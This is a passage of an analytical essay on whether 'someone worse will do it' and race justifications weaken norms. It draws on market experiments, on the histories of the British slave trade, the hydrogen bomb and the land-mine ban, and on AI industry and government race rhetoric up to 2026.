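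Traders' beliefs about what others will do explain more. In a further experiment, Ziegler and colleagues showed some traders the record of an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make a particular low-profit trade, and showed other traders the record of a session in which nobody had. Among traders who had to move first, 70% of those who saw the first record tried to make the trade, compared with 44% of those who saw the second.

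This is good evidence that expecting others to act makes people act, but it is less clear why. The record of a busy session suggests that refusing would be useless, but also that breaking the norm is common, which on Bicchieri's theory weakens people's reason to follow it. Traders who predicted that more of the others would be active were more active themselves, but when Ziegler and colleagues asked traders directly how likely they were to be pivotal, the answers did not predict their trading in the same way. This leaves room for the second explanation, though the direct question may have been too hard to answer in the middle of a market.

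Bartling and Özdemir's result and the results from the vaccine markets are compatible if a norm's strength matters as well as its existence. Bartling and Özdemir refer to a "clear" norm. In the vaccine experiments, most people (841 of 1,022) rated it inappropriate to take one euro for oneself instead of making the donation, but the disapproval was mild. An excuse may be enough to make people break a mild norm but not a strong one.

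Whether people are acting in a market may also matter. Abellan's *If I don't buy it, someone else will* classes Bartling and Özdemir's work among experiments outside markets. Ziegler and colleagues' participants traded for four rounds and could see repeated trades go through. Participants in the charity groups also became more selfish with experience. A norm might hold when people first face a choice but fail after they have watched others ignore it. Abellan planned an online market in which one, two or four potential buyers would decide in turn whether to buy a product that harms a bystander. This design could show whether adding a few other potential buyers is enough to weaken restraint in a market.

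Neither result directly shows what a spoken justification reveals. Suppose a strong norm forbids a practice in one industry, where only ten of 100 companies engage in it and all ten justify it. In a second industry with no such norm, 60 of 100 companies engage in the practice and six of them justify it. One researcher, counting the companies that engage in the practice, will correctly conclude that the norm is weaker in the second industry, and another, looking at how often those companies justify it, will correctly detect the norm in the first. Bartling and Özdemir measured behaviour, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink drew their inference from speech, so both could be right.

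AI executives explain why they build superintelligence, which is some reason to think they sense a norm against it, but they keep building it, which shows that any such norm is too weak to stop them. The building alone doesn't show that there is no norm. In the vaccine markets, an observer who saw only the trades would have thought that the participants didn't care about vaccinations, and would have been wrong about most of them.

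### Whether the argument wears a norm down

A norm that holds up during an hour in a laboratory might still weaken over years of hearing why it does not apply. The preliminary draft *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) comes closest to testing this because it puts the argument into words. The researchers surveyed 2,414 people in Germany and analysed the answers of 2,369. Each participant chose between a flight and a train journey from Munich to Paris, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between a standard and an organic cotton T-shirt. The first option in each pair was cheaper but caused higher carbon emissions. For a fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices by paying them the money they had saved or by donating to a charity that cuts emissions.

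A control group saw only the options. A second group also read neutral facts, for example that the plane and the train both had seats left and would leave as planned. A third group read these facts and the replacement argument. For the flight, the argument was that the plane would fly anyway and someone else might take the seat. Participants rated acceptability from −2 to 2, and the changes below are relative to the control group.

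| Outcome | Neutral facts only | Facts and replacement argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the flight | +3.4 points | +5.5 points |
| Chose the standard T-shirt | +3.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Chose the imported apples | −0.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Estimated share of others choosing the flight | +1.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Estimated share choosing the standard T-shirt | +2.4 points | +2.4 points |
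| Estimated share choosing the imported apples | +1.9 points | +2.0 points |
| Acceptability of the flight | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Acceptability of the standard T-shirt | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Acceptability of the imported apples | +0.13 | +0.23 |

Danzer and Holzmann conclude that excuses lead people to choose more selfishly, to think selfish choices are more common and, for some products, to find them more acceptable. People who read the argument broadly differed from the control group in these ways, but they had also read the neutral facts, which alone account for much of the change. The argument itself raised the share choosing the flight by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 600 people in each group. It did not make the flight seem more acceptable, and it made the T-shirt and the apples seem at most slightly more so.

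A fourth group read a different excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the goods might go to waste. This raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, more than twice as much as the replacement argument did. It also raised people's estimates of how common selfish choices were for all three products. Danzer and Holzmann had expected lower estimates, since the excuse implies that nobody else wants the seat. People may have adjusted their beliefs about others to suit what they wanted to do themselves. If so, an excuse could make misconduct look normal even when it gives no information about how common the misconduct is.

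Reading a sentence once in a survey is a weak test of what years of repetition might do. The vaccine markets give a hint about longer exposure, though still less than two hours. After markets that allowed several trades, participants asked for about 20 cents less to cancel a €1.50 donation than they had before. The drop was almost the same whether or not others could replace them (20.5 and 19.8 cents), so the replacement argument probably did not cause it, and repeated trading alone may have.

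Participants in these markets also overestimated how selfish their peers were, because they saw them trade and did not allow for how much the market encouraged it. This kind of mistake could slowly undermine a norm even if nobody has stopped believing in it. If each AI researcher sees competitors racing and infers that they have no qualms, each has less reason to expect restraint from the others, even if most of them privately want it.

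### Whether observers accept the argument

A justification also has to persuade the people who hear it. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the "someone worse" argument to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, telling the House of Commons that other Western countries would fill the gap with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron as its chief financial officer, said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote both men. Fastow's remark shows that a person can believe they were replaceable and still not accept that as a defence.

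Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied how replaceability affects observers' judgments of responsibility. They described a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together, and asked people how responsible each was for the success. In one case, three other carpenters could have stepped in, but only one other tailor. If each possible substitute has an even chance of being free, the chance that no substitute is available is one in eight for the carpenter and one in two for the tailor. Wu and Gerstenberg's model therefore predicts that people will hold the tailor more responsible, although both did their share. Across three experiments, the model predicted people's judgments well.

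This result doesn't show that people blame a replaceable wrongdoer less. The ship was a good outcome, and Wu and Gerstenberg studied how far each person caused it. They set aside intentions and character, which also matter when people judge wrongdoing. Even if a replaceable carpenter deserves less credit for the ship, an arms dealer may deserve just as much blame for a sale that others would have made.

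If people did judge AI companies as they judged the shipbuilders, the "someone worse" argument would be very convenient for a company that made it. The company says that others could easily replace it in building superintelligence, but that a builder as careful would be hard to find. People who believed both claims would assign the company little responsibility for a dangerous technology existing and give it much of the credit for any extra safety.

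### What does not carry over to AI companies

The stakes in all these experiments were small, from a few cents to ten euros for most choices. The mouse experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would behave better if the harm were greater. Falk and colleagues estimated that 8.9% of people deciding alone would let eight mice die for ten euros, but 58.6% did so in groups.

Their model also implies that the replacement argument should become less persuasive as the harm grows. Someone who would give up €1,000 to prevent a harm should give up €10 for a 1% chance of preventing it. If the harm is human extinction, even a 0.1% chance of preventing it should outweigh almost any private gain. An executive who accepts that the danger is real therefore cannot rely on the argument that someone else would probably take their place. They have to believe that stopping would achieve practically nothing,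 that their replacement would be worse, or that the benefits to humanity justify the risk.

None of the experiments tested the claim that the substitute would be worse. The other participants who might take the money or make the trade would have done the same harm. In the mouse groups, eight mice died whether one person agreed or all eight did, so joining in after someone else had agreed could not make matters worse. An AI company that joins a race, however, can make matters worse by speeding it up.

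The participants were also anonymous strangers. In the mouse experiment they collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so nobody could tell what they had chosen. Executives act in public and can lose staff, customers and political support if people disapprove. A norm should therefore restrain them more than an anonymous trader, but publicity also gives them more reason to justify themselves. We would expect executives to offer more justifications than laboratory participants, even if both felt the same norm.

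The heads of AI companies know one another and can negotiate, whereas participants in the mouse groups could not agree to refuse together, and traders in the vaccine markets had 14 seconds for each decision. An executive who has had years to seek a joint halt has less of an excuse than a trader who had no way to propose one. But the experimenters enforced the rules of their markets, while no authority yet enforces a halt on AI companies across different countries.

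People also choose to found or join AI companies, whereas the experimenters assigned volunteers to markets. Ziegler and colleagues found that the least scrupulous traders made little difference once everyone was replaceable. The least scrupulous people might make more difference in an industry that people with strong objections never enter. Those who do enter could then sincerely report little disapproval among their colleagues, even if the wider public disapproved.

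How replaceable an AI company is depends on what its rivals could do if it stopped. If they could quickly hire its researchers, rent its data centres and win over its customers, it would be as replaceable as a trader without a personal limit, and its restraint would achieve little. If they lacked the chips or the skill, it would be more like a trader in a market with personal limits, where each refusal counted. The leading company is probably harder to replace than the one in fifth place.

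Ziegler and colleagues' method of measuring the norm could apply to superintelligence better than their results do. A researcher could ask employees of AI companies how appropriate it is to build superintelligence before anyone can control it, and pay those who match their colleagues' most common answer. Half the employees could read that a less careful rival is close behind, and the other half that no rival is near. If both halves disapproved strongly, the norm would exist among the people doing the work, and the rival would not have changed it. If disapproval disappeared among those who read about the close rival, these employees would be treating the "someone worse" argument as an exception to the norm.

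## Earlier cases: the slave trade, the hydrogen bomb and land mines

Experiments on the replacement argument last an hour or two and don't include campaigns or treaties. Three political disputes show how similar arguments fared over years and decades. British defenders of the slave trade said that France would take it over. American officials said that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. Governments that want to keep or recover land mines have pointed to North Korea and Russia. For each case, we ask who made the argument and to whom, whether the norm already had organised support, which form the argument took, and what became of the norm.

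### The British slave trade, 1788 to 1807

The norm against shipping people from Africa as slaves already had organised support in Britain when a committee of the Privy Council, the king's advisers, began to collect evidence about the trade in 1788. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, told the House of Commons in 1789 that a society for abolition had united Quakers, other Dissenters and members of the Church of England. By April 1792 the campaign had spread much further. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, a report printed that year, opens with a "great number" of petitions, including one from the inhabitants of Edinburgh.

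Defenders of the slave trade at first denied that it did much harm. A delegate from Liverpool told the Privy Council that crews perfumed the captives' quarters with frankincense and "promoted" song and dance. Other witnesses explained that crews made chained captives dance for exercise, sometimes by whipping them. Wilberforce's and Pitt's speeches in Parliament show how the defence then changed. In the Commons debate of 2 April 1792, William Pitt, the prime minister, observed that nearly every speaker now accepted abolition as the "ultimate object" and disputed only the date.

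The argument about other countries mattered more once few members would defend the trade itself. Pitt said that people seldom stated it "in distinct terms", but he feared that it had a very wide influence. One version he reported was conditional restraint, in which his opponents claimed to be second to none in their zeal for Africa but said that prudence required Britain to wait because "the French will not abolish". He also reported the replacement argument, that France "will take up the trade, if we relinquish it". His opponents did not claim in either version that French traders would treat their captives worse. Pitt may have worded both unfairly, but he had little reason to invent them in front of the people he was answering.

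Pitt also drew an inference much like Finnemore and Sikkink's. He noticed that people outside Parliament generally believed the trade was unjust, and he suspected that this belief had led them to suppose that some irresistible necessity lay behind the trade. He added that the supposed necessity had produced "a sort of acquiescence" in the trade, so the plea of necessity was a sign of the norm but also helped people tolerate its violation.

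His answer to the argument about France began with morality. If the trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as he believed, Britain should give it up whatever other countries did. In Bicchieri's terms, he was treating the norm as a moral one, which binds people unconditionally. The rest of his answer met his opponents on their own ground:

- If every nation waited for all the others, nobody would ever stop. Pitt compared this to standing on a bank until the river has run dry.
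- Other countries could make the same argument with more justice by pointing to Britain, which had studied the trade thoroughly and kept it. Britain would then "have to answer for their crimes, as well as our own".
- France was in no position to expand. Its colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had taken three-quarters of the slaves that French colonies required, and was in revolt.
- The Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would need between £1.5 million and £2 million to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people in question. If they withdrew that money from other trades, British merchants could move into those.

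The Commons instead voted 230 to 85 for a compromise from Henry Dundas, the home secretary, to abolish the trade gradually. Wilberforce thought it a ploy to delay abolition indefinitely, and the events of the next 14 years supported his suspicion. In 1806 a member complained that even the man keenest to prolong the trade had proposed that it end in 1800, yet Parliament had still "taken no step" to complete the work (reprinted in African Business, *Slavery British MPs in their own words*, 2011).

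Parliament banned the slave trade in March 1807, after the Commons backed the bill by 283 votes to 16. By then, war with France had weakened the argument that rivals would take over the trade. The Royal Navy had driven most French and Dutch slave ships from the sea, and an act of 1806 had stopped British merchants from supplying the colonies of foreign powers. The United States also banned the import of slaves in March 1807. It is therefore hard to say how far abolition succeeded because Pitt's reasoning had won people over, and how far because nobody could then take Britain's place.

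Other countries did take over the trade once the wars ended. Slave ships, most of them bound for Brazil and Cuba, carried roughly three million more people from Africa before the trade ended in the 1860s. Pitt had expected the Portuguese and Spanish not to rush further into the trade, but both did. Britain spent decades trying to stop them. It stationed warships off West Africa and paid Spain £400,000 to give up the trade. In treaties of 1817 and 1818, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands each agreed with Britain to let their navies search each other's merchant ships and to set up joint courts to judge captured ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon began to enforce its own ban.

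Defenders of the slave trade had wanted other countries to agree to stop before Britain did. Britain stopped first and then pressed the others, which was easier once it no longer traded in slaves itself.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then had to consider a far larger bomb, the "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. The Commission expected one such bomb to obliterate 100 square miles or more. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it acknowledged that it could not make the final decision itself.

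It had asked its scientific advisers first. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, reported on 30 October that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report they called for more atomic material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not object to nuclear weapons in general. The candidate norm was only against building a weapon whose power had no inherent limit.

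The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should bind itself, and set out their views in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment, writing that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". The minority, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that it was wrong on ethical principle to start developing it. But they wanted the American commitment to depend on how the Soviet government responded. Someone can evidently believe that a technology is evil and still offer only conditional restraint, so an executive who will stop only if rivals stop may have deep objections to the work.

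The majority annex argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate if they used one. In their annex, Fermi and Rabi proposed that countries pledge not to develop the weapon. The General Advisory Committee believed that nobody could know whether a design worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments could detect such a test from outside the country. A pledge might therefore have worked without inspectors on Soviet territory. The United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from radioactive debris that its aircraft had collected.

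The case for building came from inside the government too. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were sure that the Soviets would not hesitate and made the race argument, that the United States should build the bomb first. They also feared that holding back would look like weakness. The physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon pressed for a crash programme. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that Truman complained that military leaders were rushing him into the project, although he was probably inclined to approve it anyway.

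On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers. By later accounts, he asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and decided within minutes. That left open whether the Soviets would hold back if the United States did, which the pledge would have tested, and whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would require an American one, which the committee's majority denied. If a rival's ability to build is reason enough to build, no norm can restrain a country that has a capable rival.

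Truman's public explanation was much thinner. He said it was his responsibility to see that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum. He also said he had told the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", which made an enormous new project sound routine. The New York Review of Books says the announcement was as low-key as possible, and notes that in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

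One reason is that the public had hardly heard of the rule he was rejecting. Newspapers had begun to write about the weapon, but the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, and no movement or petitions supported it. A researcher who studied only Truman's public words would have found no special justification for building the bomb and might have concluded that nobody had objected, even though Truman's own scientific advisers had told the government in writing that it should never exist. When objections are secret, the lack of a public justification is therefore poor evidence about whether insiders objected.

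The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Soviet scientists had begun work before Truman's decision, so the Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union was already trying to build one. Washington never offered a pledge, so it is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted one. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a retrospective on the declassified report, still judged the committee's opposition basically correct.

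Oppenheimer went from opposing the hydrogen bomb to supporting it in 1951, after Teller's work showed that it was feasible. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build one. But he also told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, a motive that did not depend on the Soviet Union.

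### Land mines, 1997 to 2026

The ban on anti-personnel mines had both a movement and a treaty. Earlier talks at the United Nations had required every state's consent and achieved little. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how he worked with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers. Members of the resulting Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep the weapon, and no country can join with reservations. By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. China, Russia and the United States never joined.

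Finnemore and Sikkink had read the American explanation about Korea as recognition of the norm, and for some time American conduct supported that reading. Between 1991 and 2014 the United States used a single anti-personnel munition, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to an American policy announcement reported by Just Security. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration gave up producing the mines and limited their use to Korea, which implied that the norm applied everywhere else. Officials justified the exception by citing the peninsula's "unique circumstances", according to DVIDS, the American military's news service.

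The exception later expanded beyond Korea. In 2020 Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy. The White House said the policy could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries", a reason that could apply to any war. *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022) reported that Joe Biden's administration again limited the exception to Korea in June 2022. But at the end of 2024 the administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and called this a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers.

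On 2 December 2025, in Trump's second term, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the limit again. His memorandum for the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, calls for a new policy with "no geographic limits" and lets regional commanders approve the use of mines in the meantime. Part of its reasoning is that mines help American forces against enemies who "may be numerically superior". Much the same worry, that a large army might invade South Korea, once justified an exception for that country and now helps justify having no geographic limits. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, from a Quaker lobby group, again lists the United States as a producer of anti-personnel mines.

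The memorandum keeps part of the norm. American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up deactivation feature, and they must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The department still accepts that nobody should leave mines that go on killing after a war, but it rejects the wider rule against the weapon. People could likewise abandon a ban on superintelligence and keep the rule about control.

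The withdrawals from the treaty itself were a sharper break. In March 2025 the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) recommended leaving, citing Russia's aggression. Finland followed, and in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* its president pointed to the country's long border with Russia, "which is not a party to the Ottawa Agreement". Space War reported that the foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, regretted having "a neighbour who does not respect international agreements".

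The three Baltic exits took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. They were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines again (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Ukraine, which could not withdraw while at war, declared that it had suspended the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

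None of these governments used the replacement argument, since Finnish mines would not replace Russian ones. Their reasoning is closer to the race argument, with Russia as the rival that would not hold back. But Russia was already outside the treaty when all five countries joined, so its absence alone can't explain why they left. They changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines there on a huge scale, which made going without mines look much more dangerous.

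The departing governments also defended themselves much as the United States had in 1997. Stubb told his critics that he understood them and that Finland remained strongly committed to international law. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported that the four defence ministers promised to keep protecting civilians. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, governments that explain themselves so carefully recognise the norm. These governments probably did, but they left anyway. Similar justifications accompanied the norm's rise in the 1990s and its retreat in the 2020s, so a justification does not show whether a norm is gaining or losing strength.

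The reaction of the remaining members is a better guide, and it was mixed. At their meeting in December 2025, Abramson reported, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the countries that were leaving. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak. But the members flatly rejected Ukraine's suspension. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty around the same time, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) put the membership at 162. The norm is weakening along Russia's border and in Washington, but most countries still formally accept it.

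### What differed between the cases

In all three cases, people argued about what rivals would do. The norm against the slave trade eventually won, the norm against the hydrogen bomb failed to stop it, and the norm against land mines is now losing ground. The use of such an argument therefore does not tell us how a dispute will end. The cases differ in ways that may have affected the outcome.

| | Slave trade | Hydrogen bomb | Land mines |
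|---|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition | Petitions and a long parliamentary campaign | A committee of scientists, in secret | An international campaign and a treaty |
| Way to check on rivals | Searching ships | Detecting test explosions | Members report on themselves, but Russia is not a member |
| Way to bind rivals | Treaties, payments and naval force | A proposed pledge that Washington never offered | None for states that stay outside |
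| Feared cost of abstaining alone | Lost trade | Military inferiority | Weakness against an invasion |

Organised opposition probably mattered most at the start. Abolitionists lost the vote in 1792 but could return year after year because the petitioners and parliamentary leaders were still there. The General Advisory Committee had one chance to persuade the president, and its members could not appeal to the public without revealing secrets. The campaign against land mines was among the most successful of the twentieth century, yet it could not keep Finland in the treaty.

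Verification alone did not decide the outcome either. Detecting a hydrogen bomb test looked easier than searching slave ships across an ocean, but this ability was useless while nobody in power wanted an agreement to verify. Britain built its system of searches and courts after deciding to end the slave trade.

Binding the rivals seems to have been more important. Britain could do it, slowly and at great expense, because it had the world's strongest navy. The founders of the Ottawa Convention got a strict treaty in fourteen months by leaving out the countries that would have blocked it. This choice was reasonable and spared a great many people from mines, but it left Russia unbound. When members bordering Russia left the treaty 28 years later, they gave Russia as their reason.

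The consequences of abstaining alone may explain even more. If France had taken over the whole slave trade, British merchants and planters would have lost money, but France could not have used the trade to conquer Britain. A country without hydrogen bombs or land mines might fear conquest by a rival that had them. The argument about rivals is harder to resist when the rival could use the thing against whoever abstained. AI executives' versions of the argument involve both kinds of risks, since a company that stopped would lose business and its leaders warn that their country could lose its security.

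Three cases can't establish how often the argument defeats a norm. These are famous, and the people involved argued openly or left good records. Nobody has counted the forgotten disputes in which someone said "others will do it anyway." Three cases are also too few to show which of the four differences between them mattered, and Britain's war with France may have mattered as much as any of the four.

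The verdicts also depend on the date. A historian writing in 1800 would have called the norm against the slave trade a failure in Britain, and one writing in 2015 would have called the norm against land mines a success. Even the hydrogen bomb case looks different after 1968, when governments opened a treaty for signature under which most countries have since promised never to build nuclear weapons, though the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs.

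## Whether the race argument has made racing normal

In 1792 William Pitt suspected that talk of necessity had led the British public to put up with a slave trade that most people thought unjust. Some critics of the AI industry suspect that talk of a race has had a similar effect. They think the executives' justifications help weaken a norm against building superintelligence, because people who often hear that nobody can slow down stop expecting anyone to try.

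### From regrettable to required

Racing could become normal in three stages. At first, people who race say they regret it but have no choice. Later, they and their listeners come to expect it. Finally, they treat it as required, and anyone who wants to slow down has to explain why.

| | Regrettable but forced | Expected | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain themselves | People who race | Nobody | People who want to slow down |
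| What speakers say about AI's dangers | They admit them and say when they would stop | They seldom mention them | They call slowing down the real danger |
| How listeners respond | They ask whether the reason is true | They let it pass | They criticise calls for restraint |

"Normal" can mean that people expect racing or that they approve of it. In Bicchieri's theory, a social norm requires both expectation and approval, so only the last stage would be a norm in favour of racing. That norm might be "do not slow down while a rival continues".

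Repeating the race argument could move people through the stages by changing what they expect of others. The German survey on carbon emissions is tentative evidence of this effect. Repetition can also give companies an interest in the argument, because if a government drops a safety rule to win a race, the companies that benefit have a reason to keep saying there is a race.

If a justification for racing suggests a norm against it, as Finnemore and Sikkink's inference implies, then a justification for slowing down suggests a norm in favour of racing. The most useful evidence is therefore who has to justify their choice, to whom, and whether this is changing.

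### Who first spoke of a race

Warnings about race talk predate ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race talk and an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and making conflict more likely. They thought the talk partly reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) described a race as having "long since established itself" in practice and in less public discussions.

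Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing the AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

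In Transformer's account, neither man treated racing as a regrettable necessity. This is a problem for the idea of three tidy stages, because some people in the industry were already treating the race as a duty within about two years of Altman's and Musk's worried emails about Google. If racing has become normal, it may be because more people now repeat the confident version of the argument, not because the worried version gradually turned into it.

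In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", ÓhÉigeartaigh criticised the story that the United States and China are racing towards an AI that would give the winner lasting dominance. According to a Transformer article that draws on research he co-wrote, he calls the story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that the real race is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also called the contest "more a convenient fiction", but its reason was that advances spread so quickly that a lead means little.

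*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes ÓhÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He objects to the claim that two countries are already racing for that advantage.

Many of the people who spread the story gained from it. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, whose chief executives warned of Chinese progress, received military contracts, and that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake". It also names its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race, which makes the account more credible. But people can profit from a story that is true, and the Chinese plan of 2017 shows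 that the idea of a contest, at least, was not purely an American invention.

### The race as an argument against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how people use the race argument to justify removing safety oversight. Abiri coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling this oversight so that it can dominate AI. The belief assumes that a lead gained this way will last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the oversight did.

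Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up oversight for a lead of a few months loses more than it gains. But the same figures also support the case against a pause, because a country with a lead of only a few months could lose it by pausing for that long.

Much of Abiri's evidence is what officials and companies told each other. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said America should out-innovate China and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". When the government asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan that spring, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their replies in terms of international competition. OpenAI warned that state laws could "undermine America's leadership position", and Google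 asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

These replies are closer to the last stage than to the first. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes the country in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. A company that used the argument about China only to excuse building superintelligence would not need it for a copyright request, so by 2025 the race had become a general reason for giving OpenAI what it wanted.

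The government used similar language. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which Lawfare says had imposed basic safety reporting. Trump's Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The change had begun before he returned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to" AGI.

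Abiri found a comparable pattern in Beijing, though he warns that the evidence is circumstantial because the Chinese government deliberates in secret. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept requirements that companies file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Even if fear of falling behind explains the change, Chinese companies still had duties that many American politicians would have called a handicap.

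Abiri selected these quotations to illustrate a thesis and did not count how often officials argued the other way. The quotations show that the race argument is common and respectable in Washington, but not that it persuaded anyone who didn't already dislike regulation.

### What the counts can show

A count would be better evidence of a trend. For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for any description of AI development as a contest, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". They also classified each description by whether the writer or speaker used it to press for change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the description itself.

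The number of articles that described a contest grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used the idea of a contest to explain the world, which is what we would expect once people take a race for granted. But a growing share used it to press for change or criticised it, so the idea was attracting more argument. The Americans who most often used it to press for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

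These numbers support the second reading only weakly. The researchers counted ordinary commercial rivalry as well as claims that nobody can afford to slow down, and the period they studied ends three years before ChatGPT's release. The 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission are more recent, but a single document can't show a rise. To test for normalisation, a researcher could follow congressional hearings over several years and count how often people who want faster development admit that it is dangerous, and how often people who want slower development promise that China won't win. If racing is becoming normal, the first number should fall and the second should rise.

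### Officials who do not apologise

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the race argument bluntly on 8 September 2026, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins.

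Two days before Bessent spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best.

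Pachocki and Hubinger kept working on AI, but they spoke as though they owed others an explanation. Bessent, in these remarks, mentioned no danger from AI except that China might lead. He still treated racing as needing some explanation, since "Because the Chinese won't pause" implies that a pause might be acceptable if they would. But if "nothing else matters", the danger can't outweigh the race. Reporters chose that remark, from a political event, for its bluntness, and Bessent was more measured on other occasions.

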